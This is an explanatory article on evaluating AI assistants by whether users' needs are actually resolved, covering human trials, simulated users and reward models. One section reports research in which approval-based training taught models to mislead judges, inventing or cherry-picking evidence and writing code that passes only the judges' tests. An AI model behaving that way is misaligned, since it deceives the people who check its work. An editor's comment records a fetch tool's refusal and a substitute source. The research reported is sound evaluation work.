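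Explaining a failure from a transcript takes more judgement than scoring an answer. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) had two expert raters assess how the models communicated in 12 of these conversations. When a model failed to reply, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour.

### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether developers could have predicted these results without recruiting anyone. They first tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions from the ten scenarios. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with its users' scores. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons for choosing the next step and in all 30 for identifying conditions, and exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users'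 scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

GPT-4o then took the participants' place, playing a patient with no medical knowledge who consulted each of the three models. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right next step 57% of the time, both higher rates than real people achieved.

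Simulated patients' results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose the wrong one. With GPT-4o as the assistant, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated results were unrelated to human ones. The patients were simulated with one simple prompt and one 2024 model, and better simulators may match people more closely.

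The team added the tests without people after registering its plan, so those tests are more exploratory than the comparison with the control group. The differences are large, though.

### ChatBench

The same gap appears on ordinary exam questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. Half tried each of the nine questions themselves before using the assistant, and the others used it from the start.

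Testing a model alone in an unrealistic way can create part of the apparent gap between its accuracy and that of people using it. The gap averaged 21 percentage points when the model could reply only with a letter, but 10 points when it could answer freely.

The model's free answers were still a poor predictor of which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation between the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with the model was about 0.45 across questions. If the two had been equally accurate on each question, the limited number of answers would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.9.

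GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher when the models were tested alone, 9 points higher among people who went straight to the assistant, and 5 points higher among those who first tried the question themselves. Given the smaller leads, a developer with a tight budget might reasonably choose a different model.

The people who answered before using the assistant corrected 54% of their wrong answers afterwards and abandoned 10% of their right ones. At those rates, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.54 = 72% right with help. This is a much better result than in the medical study, where the control group could search the web and participants had to describe symptoms in their own words.

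Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user copying the question almost exactly, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues looked closely at questions that the model always got right alone but that a user then got wrong:

| What the model did in these conversations | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the correct answer | 36% | 23% |
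| Gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| Gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these conversations, users had asked a related but different question, often leaving out something needed to solve a mathematics problem, so they usually had not ignored good advice. GPT-4o assigned these labels, so the exact shares are less certain than the scores.

People also reached correct answers on questions that a model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these successful conversations, the model gave the correct answer, apparently helped by the way the user asked. In others, the user spotted the model's mistake and chose the right option, which happened more often with the weaker model.

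### What programmers liked and what saved them time

Programming offers another convenient answer key, because software can test whether code works. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, some had a chat assistant, and others had autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The models are now long out of date, but the study compared what programmers liked with what they achieved:

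| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b but liked it less. The larger model's chat replies took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other models', and its autocomplete users often complained that it ignored the surrounding code. Choosing between the two by ratings or acceptance would have favored CodeLlama-7b, which saved programmers no time.

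Three models are too few to show that preferences and productivity are unrelated in general, and GPT-3.5 ranked first on every measure. It was the only model that saved people a statistically significant amount of time compared with working without AI. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later, and this measure matched the time savings better than acceptance did. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Similarly, it may be worth checking whether users of chat assistants keep what they copied.

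Experienced programmers can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed they had been 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), so a survey would have wrongly suggested that AI saved them time.

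### Training for approval

If people approve of some wrong answers, training a model to win approval may produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from a model before and after its reinforcement learning. For reading questions, the training used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two replies, and the other on judgements of similar reading questions. For programming, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had checked programs with a few simple tests.

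| Training | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general preferences | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by choosing evidence selectively or inventing it. Their programs were harder to read and could pass the judges' own tests while failing the full test set.

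The conditions made the judges easy to mislead. They had three minutes for a reading question whose passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Without the answer key, the training would have looked like a clear improvement. Wen and colleagues also used small models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer, larger ones. But users of an assistant are often in the same position, with little time and no easy way to check its answers.

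### Assigned tasks and people's own needs

In all the studies with assigned tasks, people worked on someone else's problem. Bean and colleagues' participants earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms, and ChatBench's earned 10 cents per correct answer. A person in real pain would try harder and could answer questions that the written scenario didn't cover. They might also be frightened or leave out something embarrassing, so it is hard to say whether the medical results would be better or worse with real patients.

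Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, think written scenarios are not enough to test how accurate these tools are. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and any care they use as episodes occur at home. This would test real needs, but someone would have to work out the right answer afterwards, and some illnesses clear up before that can be done.

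In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people took a health question of their own to two assistants in random order, rated each on qualities such as helpfulness and relevance, and said which they preferred. This is a sound way to compare how well people felt each assistant resolved their question, but opinions alone can't show whether either assistant was right, even when people choose what to ask.

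METR's trial combined real needs with random assignment. Developers listed tasks they already intended to do, and METR then decided at random, for each one, whether they could use AI. The outcome was the time each task took. A similar trial could work for refunds, using people who already have a claim to make and recording the date they are paid.

Relying on known answers also limits what researchers can test. They can check whether a diagnosis is correct or a program works, but advice on a difficult conversation with a relative has no known answer to check against. They can still check some parts of open-ended tasks, such as whether a letter has the right address.

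### Repeating the tests with newer models

Models change faster than researchers publish studies of them. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the journal version came out in February 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with members of the public and 2026 models. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* still relied on the original study for evidence about real users.

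The study's figures are not estimates for current assistants, which may ask better questions and give clearer recommendations. But more medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions. The 2024 models already did so 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so any large improvement would have to come from the conversation.

Testing newer models without users can't settle this, and the results depend on the test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. Changing the test format raised their average score from 63.6% to 70.1%.

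METR tried to repeat its programming trial, starting in August 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Researchers who test everyday assistants may soon face the same difficulty, since a control group without AI will become less typical of the public. Comparing two assistants avoids this problem, but it can't show whether either is better than having no assistant.

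### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends mostly on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

people per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises z₁ to 2.81.

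| Success rates | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% and 50% | About 90 | About 155 |
| 40% and 50% | About 385 | About 650 |
| 45% and 50% | About 1,560 | About 2,650 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A team that can recruit only 100 people per group can expect to detect little besides very large effects.

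A study can need fewer people if it measures the outcome with a score that has many possible values. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) planned for 35 physicians per group to detect a 16-point difference in diagnostic performance, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. It raised the target to 42 per group to allow for about 15% dropout.

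The formula assumes one answer per person. Two answers from the same person are usually more alike than answers from two different people, so they carry less information. If the correlation between them is 0.3, then 600 answers from 300 people carry as much information as about 600 / 1.3, or 460, independent answers. Bean and colleagues treated their 600 responses per group as independent, which makes the results look somewhat more precise than they are. The difference in naming conditions is large enough that it would remain after correcting for this.

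Adding more people doesn't make up for having too few tasks. If a study has only ten scenarios, one unusually hard scenario can noticeably move the average, however many people attempt it. It is generally better to have each person do a few tasks from a large pool, and to use a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks, as *The Decision to Verify* did.

### What to decide before the study begins

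Researchers should publish their plan before they see any results. For the refund test, it would need to cover:

1. **The main outcome.** The person names the right company and the right deadline. Someone who gets only one of these counts as wrong, or as partly right if the plan says so.
2. **Felt resolution.** Everyone answers "Is your problem solved?" before seeing the correct answer. The plan should also list, as an outcome, the share who say yes but are wrong.
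3. **The comparison.** The plan states what the control group may use and how the team will find out if people used a different assistant anyway.
4. **The assistant.** The team keeps the same model version and settings throughout, and publishes them.
5. **Missing data.** The plan says when to stop recruiting, whom to exclude and how to count people who leave partway through.

The last item is easy to neglect. In the medical study, a technical fault stopped two of the models from replying, and the team had to replace 98 participants and change its stopping rule. Another 101 people left after the tasks had begun, but at similar rates in all four groups, so this probably did little harm. If people had mostly left one assistant's group in frustration, the remaining answers would have made that assistant look better than it was.

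Some details can wait until the study is running. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) registered its protocol before participants started. It registered its statistical plan later, but before anyone on the team could see which group had done better. This timing still prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they hoped for.

<!-- For the editor: the researcher's query on S17 is still open. The fetch tool refused the Bean et al. preprint as "not to be used"; this section relies on the journal copy supplied. Please confirm that the refusal does not cover it before publication. -->

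## Testing with simulated users

A trial with people can take months, and the developer may have replaced the assistant by then. Many developers therefore test with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a problem to solve. The simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations with a new version of the assistant overnight. Because the developer wrote the problem, they also know what outcome to look for.

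### The parts of a simulated user

For the traveller with the cancelled flight, a test might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden goal | Get the money back for a cancelled flight |
| Facts to reveal gradually | An online agency took the payment. Mention this in the second message, or earlier if the assistant asks about the booking. |
| Stopping rule | Stop on receiving a letter that is ready to send, or after ten messages |
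| Check of the final state | The letter is addressed to the agency, and the assistant has mentioned the 30-day limit |

The assistant sees only the messages. The rule for when the simulated user reveals facts is very important, because a user that states everything at once reduces the test to answering a fully specified question.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

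The AI agent can look up and change orders, and must follow the shop's written policy. When the simulated customer has finished, it sends a stop marker, and a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state. In this example, the only change should be the return of the water bottle, and the agent's messages must include both amounts. To make sure each task had a single correct result, the researchers ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity.

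An agent that returns the wrong item fails this check, however polite it is, but an agent can pass if it returns the right item and breaks the shop's policy by not asking the customer to confirm first.

Later benchmarks extend the design. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds telecom tasks in which the user can also operate tools, as in technical support. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers tasks that span several services and involve searches, bookings, changes and cancellations.

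### Succeeding every time

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks and 35% of their airline tasks. Those scores are out of date, but the paper also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, that is still useful. It is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each independent attempt has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight of eight attempts succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

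An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but a customer usually gets only one attempt.

To estimate pass^k, the researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate for eight in a row is 9 / 45, or 20%. With ten successes, it is 100%. The estimate for a single task is therefore very rough, and only the average over many tasks is informative.

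Two agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both resolve 90% of requests, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent's failures are much easier to find because they happen every time.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was about 25%. With the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have been only 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

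### Requests split into pieces

τ-bench doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation itself. To measure this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks in one message and in several. They split 600 complete requests into pieces. One asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other details one message at a time.

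GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Each conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each format. GPT-4.1's results were fairly typical:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
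| Writing code | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Writing database queries | 93% | 87% | 46% |
| Solving maths problems | 92% | 90% | 71% |

Across all models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time. They were only 5% lower when all the pieces came in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude, roughly a model's best performance, is the 90th percentile of its ten scores on a request. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task on a good run, but bad runs became much more common.

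The scoring explains part of this contrast. Four of the six kinds of task allow only a score of 0 or 100. If a model succeeds in all ten runs with the original request and in four of ten with the split one, its average falls by 60 points. But its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, so the whole loss counts as lost reliability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applied the same measures to ten models answering questions. When the models could look up documents, the loss was mostly in the worst runs, but when they answered from memory, good and bad runs both got worse.

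The models tended to answer before they had all the facts and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier facts in every message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 65%, still far below its 93% on the original requests. Splitting the request did no harm in a translation task, where the models could translate each new piece separately.

Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, so 39% is not an estimate for ordinary chats. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues think real conversations may well go worse, since users can misunderstand, give up or never supply everything the assistant needs.

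### Newer models

When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss in accuracy was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kinds of task on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They found that the loss from splitting requests varied with the model and the task, and that models did not necessarily lose less if they did better on complete requests.

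They also tested whether the assistant's own earlier replies cause the trouble. Replacing all of those replies with "Acknowledged" and generating the final answer again raised scores by only 2.7 points on average. But 64% of 237 conversations that had gone wrong contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Some of those improvements were probably luck, because the researchers tried replacing about six replies per conversation.

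It is still unclear why models lose track. Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of ability (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on maths problems, which fits this view.

Replies can also get worse in a conversation when every user message is complete. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used prepared conversations of up to eight user messages, each of which made sense by itself. A judge model compared each model's reply to the last message in a conversation with its reply to that message alone. A score below 50 means the judge usually preferred the reply to the message alone. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B scored 53.2. The judge compared only single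 replies, so these scores don't measure how often users would have left without what they needed.

Scores were also lower on follow-ups in two other tests. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions instead of a simulated user, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Follow-ups may be harder to answer, and the *ToolTurns* judge did not see the tool results from earlier requests, so neither drop measures only the effect of conversation.

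### Settling for an inferior option

An assistant can also end a conversation too early, with an option that is acceptable but not the best available. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Each of its 480 scenarios pairs a request, such as a cheap flight, with three unstated needs. For the flight, these are, in order of importance, no stops, a short journey and daytime travel. One of 11 options is the best fit.

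The simulated user follows fixed rules. If the assistant asks about a particular need, the user reveals it. If the assistant asks whether anything else matters, the user reveals only the most important need that the current option doesn't meet.

In one version of the test, the user states an unmet preference, while in the other, the user says "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. Five text models, including Claude Opus 4.6, took the second version with only the transcript, which doesn't record the hesitation. They settled on an inferior option in 69.7% of conversations. When the researchers told them at each turn whether the user's need was still unresolved, this fell to 26.7%, and the share of conversations that ended with the best option rose from 27% to 64%.

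A real assistant has no such label. But on a subset of 48 scenarios, even a label that always read "unresolved" raised success from 35% to 53%, while correct labels raised it to 68%. Assistants might therefore do better if they were slower to assume the user is finished, although real users could find the extra questions tiresome.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The tasks included planning trips and choosing gifts.

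| | People | Simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Wrote politely | 5% | 99.8% |
| Average tokens per message | 37 | 178 |
| Own rating of detail (out of 2) | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Own rating of practical usefulness (out of 2) | 1.57 | 2.00 |

Outside raters gave the simulated conversations 1.87 out of 2 for detail and 1.82 for usefulness, so the simulated users were too generous. That explains only part of the gap between their ratings and those of human users. The human users may have had stricter standards, and they talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Ratings that are nearly always 2 can't distinguish a good assistant from a mediocre one.

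### Success rates with people

The more important question is whether assistants succeed equally often with simulated users and with people. Two 2026 studies tested this by having people play the customer in τ-bench.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Simulated customers tended to give more details at once and push back less when the agent made a mistake. The simulated patients in the medical study by Bean and colleagues also did better than real participants.

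*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The study used three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With participants in the United States the average was similar, at 45.2%, but within each level the two rates differed by 15 points on average. The agent succeeded with people 31% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

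Some of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task only five times, so five failures on a task may just have been bad luck, and the task would probably have had fewer failures in a second simulation too.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Over the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could easily mistake the higher success rate for an improvement in the assistant.

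A single simulated user can also hide differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with people. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated users but about a quarter of those with people. Most failures with people came from the user's side, such as misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would see too few of these user errors.

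The best evidence for simulation comes from Zhou and colleagues. They grouped tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the average gap between success with a simulator and success with people. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the gap was 9.6 points, while separate groups of people differed by 8.1. The closest simulator therefore predicted people's results almost as well as another group of people did. However, it was the best of 31, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is, and a newer model, GPT-5.1, had a gap of 17 points. Making a simulator more realistic is also difficult. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, its gap grew from 18 to 29 points on a set of 50 tasks.

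Zhou and colleagues also found that participants often disagreed with the database check. Participants considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check can be too strict, since it may reject a reasonable alternative solution. But some participants may have overlooked a wrong booking, in which case their approval shows only that they felt their need was resolved.

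### When simulation is good enough

Simulation is a good way to screen versions of an assistant. If the developer tests two versions with the same simulator and tasks, much of the simulator's bias affects them equally. The bias doesn't always cancel out, because a version that asks too few questions benefits more from simulated users who volunteer everything. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people test them on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

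Simulation also helps developers find failures they can reproduce. Once the developer knows about the misaddressed letter, they can run the simulated traveller 100 times before every release. If the assistant writes to the airline in five of those runs, it has a fault that needs fixing, even if no real traveller would phrase the request in exactly the same way.

But simulation alone can't show what share of real needs an assistant resolves. Even if simulated users were perfectly realistic, the developer would still have to choose how many tasks of each kind to include, and that choice affects the overall rate, just as the mix of returns and billing disputes did for the two shops. The developer needs real conversations to learn the true mix and to discover needs that nobody thought to test.

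## What per-turn ratings and reward models miss

Most developers already have a reward model and can score every reply in a log overnight. It is much harder to find out whether users' needs were resolved. If high scores reliably went with resolved needs, developers would have little reason to run surveys, recruit participants or build simulated users. Developers can check whether scores and resolution go together in their own assistant's conversations.

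### Comparing scores with outcomes

The check needs a sample of conversations with known outcomes, for example from a later survey or a test with known answers. It has four steps:

1. Score each reply with the reward model, along with about 20 other replies that an assistant might have given to the same message. Record the share of these alternatives that the reply beats.
2. Average the shares over the conversation, and keep the lowest one too, since an average can hide a single bad reply.
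3. Label the outcome by a method that doesn't involve the reward model.
4. Sort the conversations by score and outcome, and read samples of those where the two disagree.

Reward model training uses only the differences between scores for replies to the same message, so interpreting a reply's score requires scores for alternative replies to that message. Raw scores from different conversations may not be comparable. For example, a reward model could add three points to its score for every reply about refunds, and none for replies about recipes, without changing the training loss.

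With 1,000 conversations, and the upper half by average share counted as high-scoring, the result might look like this:

| | Resolved | Not resolved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-scoring | 380 | 120 | 500 |
| Low-scoring | 220 | 280 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The missed-failure rate is the share of failed conversations that had high scores, here 120 / 400, or 30%. If scores were unrelated to the outcome, the rate would be 50%, because half of all conversations count as high-scoring, so these invented scores are useful. But a developer who reviewed only the low-scoring conversations would miss those 120 failures.

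The share of failures that a reward model misses depends on the cut-off for a high score. If 80% of conversations counted as high-scoring, scores unrelated to whether the user's need was resolved would miss 80% of failures, so comparing two reward models is fair only at the same cut-off.

Errors in the outcome labels can also produce apparent misses. If all 500 high-scoring conversations had met the user's need, but a conversation classifier wrongly labeled 10% of them as failures, the table would show 50 missed failures. Using the same language model to score replies and label outcomes can hide real misses, because the model can make the same mistake in both tasks, so the score and the label agree.

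The 220 low-scoring successes are worth reading too. Some will be plain answers to easy questions, and others conversations that started badly and recovered. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that users can be more satisfied when a system recovers from an early error than when its replies are consistently mediocre.

For each missed failure, it helps to note whether someone rating the reply at the time could have known it would fail. If so, a better rater or reward model might have caught it. If not, the developer needs information from later in the conversation or from outside it.

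### Ranking assistants

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of reply scores. The study gave seven assistants the same 1,000 requests from a Chinese AI assistant's logs, all from sessions in which the user had given negative feedback. A reward model compared the assistants' replies in pairs. Separately, a simulated user continued each conversation and decided when to leave.

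| Assistant | Strength by reply scores | Resolved | Abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max | +0.170 | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | +0.047 | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| Hunyuan-3 | +0.028 | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.010 | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.014 | 37.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.110 | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.132 | 30.7% | 1.9% |

The rank correlation between reply scores and resolution was 0.86, so a developer choosing among these assistants by reply scores would have done reasonably well. The top-scoring assistant's resolution rate was 3.9 percentage points below the highest rate, a gap that could partly be chance.

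As with the averaged turn scores in *FACE*, a good ranking of systems doesn't show that the scores can identify individual failures. A simulated user judged the outcomes without an answer key, so both it and the reward model could have accepted wrong information.

Abandonment was almost unrelated to resolution across the assistants (a correlation of 0.11). The simulated users who gave up typically found the replies fairly easy to follow but made little progress. With Claude Opus 4.8, their final ratings averaged 3.53 out of 5 for how well the replies suited their way of thinking and 1.55 for progress towards their goal. A rater who rewards clarity could easily like such replies.

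The reward model in this comparison was also unusually good. Hong and colleagues tested it on 800 pairs of replies in which the logs indicated which one the user preferred:

| Judge | Agreed with the user's preference |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose reward model | 57% |
| General AI models prompted to judge | 55% to 65% |
| Reward model used for the comparison | 77% |
| The same model with a short profile of the user | 82% |
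| Human annotators | 83% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a developer with an ordinary reward model shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.86. The best model was trained on cases where users asked for a new reply, on the assumption that they preferred the new reply to the old one. Some test pairs also came from users asking for a new reply, which may have improved the model's results.

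The requests also give some idea of what users dislike. Wordiness, misunderstanding the user's intent and leaving the task incomplete accounted for 63.8% of the original failures, and factual errors for only 6.8%. But someone had noticed a problem in each of these sessions. Users often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so factual errors are probably more common in sessions nobody complained about.

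### Needs that the first message leaves out

A reply can fit the user's message without meeting the user's need. Liu and colleagues also measured how much a reward model's preferences change when its input includes the user's complaint.

They used 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user seemed to complain about the first reply. For each, GPT-4o-mini wrote a "fresh" reply from the original request alone and a "revised" reply with the original reply and the complaint also in view. A reward model compared the replies twice, once with only the request as context and once with the complaint as well.

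| Comparison | Win rate with the complaint | Win rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised reply against fresh reply | 48% | 19% |
| Revised reply against original reply | 89% | 61% |
| Original model's second attempt against its first | 58% | 25% |
| Fresh reply against original reply | 81% | 86% |

The reward model scored the original model's first attempt higher than its second 75% of the time when the user's complaint was left out of the input, even though the user had apparently been unhappy with the first attempt. Adding the complaint usually made the second attempt score higher. It didn't help every new reply, though. The last row shows that it slightly lowered the win rate of the fresh reply, which GPT-4o-mini had written without the complaint.

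The low figures without the complaint don't necessarily mean that the reward model judged badly. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. The second reply might contain only the line of code that adds the label, which is what the user wants by then but would be a poor answer to the original request. Anyone who has seen only the first message could reasonably prefer the complete chart.

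The score is missing information, and a developer can supply some of it by scoring each reply again after the user responds. This takes little extra work, but it helps only if the user says what was wrong. The traveller said "thanks" and never complained about the letter, so scoring the letter again with that response as context would probably raise its score.

Even with the complaint, the revised reply won only 48% of comparisons with the fresh one. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the original models, so its fresh replies may already have avoided many of the problems. The model had also identified the complaints, and it often mislabelled messages in whole conversations, so some of them may have been ordinary follow-ups.

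The study used a single reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3RM, which is now old, and newer ones may score the replies differently. The users never saw the new replies, so nobody knows which would have met their needs. The original models' second attempts beat their first attempts 58% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M but 74% in WildChat, where the assistants were GPT models.

Training an assistant to guess what users will later ask for can lower its scores on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on either fresh or revised replies. With data from WildChat, revised replies led to higher scores than fresh ones on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lower scores on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. Mistral-7B, one of the models, scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on revised replies and 51.7 after training on fresh ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that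 learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant can also ask for the missing fact, but a question is hard to rate on its own. "Did you book directly or through an agency?" gives the traveller nothing they can use yet. A page of advice about the airline's form looks more helpful until the traveller says they booked through an agency.

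Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary ratings teach models to guess for this reason. They proposed judging a question by the reply that follows it:

1. Several annotators receive the same ambiguous request, and each has their own idea of what it means.
2. The assistant offers a direct answer and some clarifying questions.
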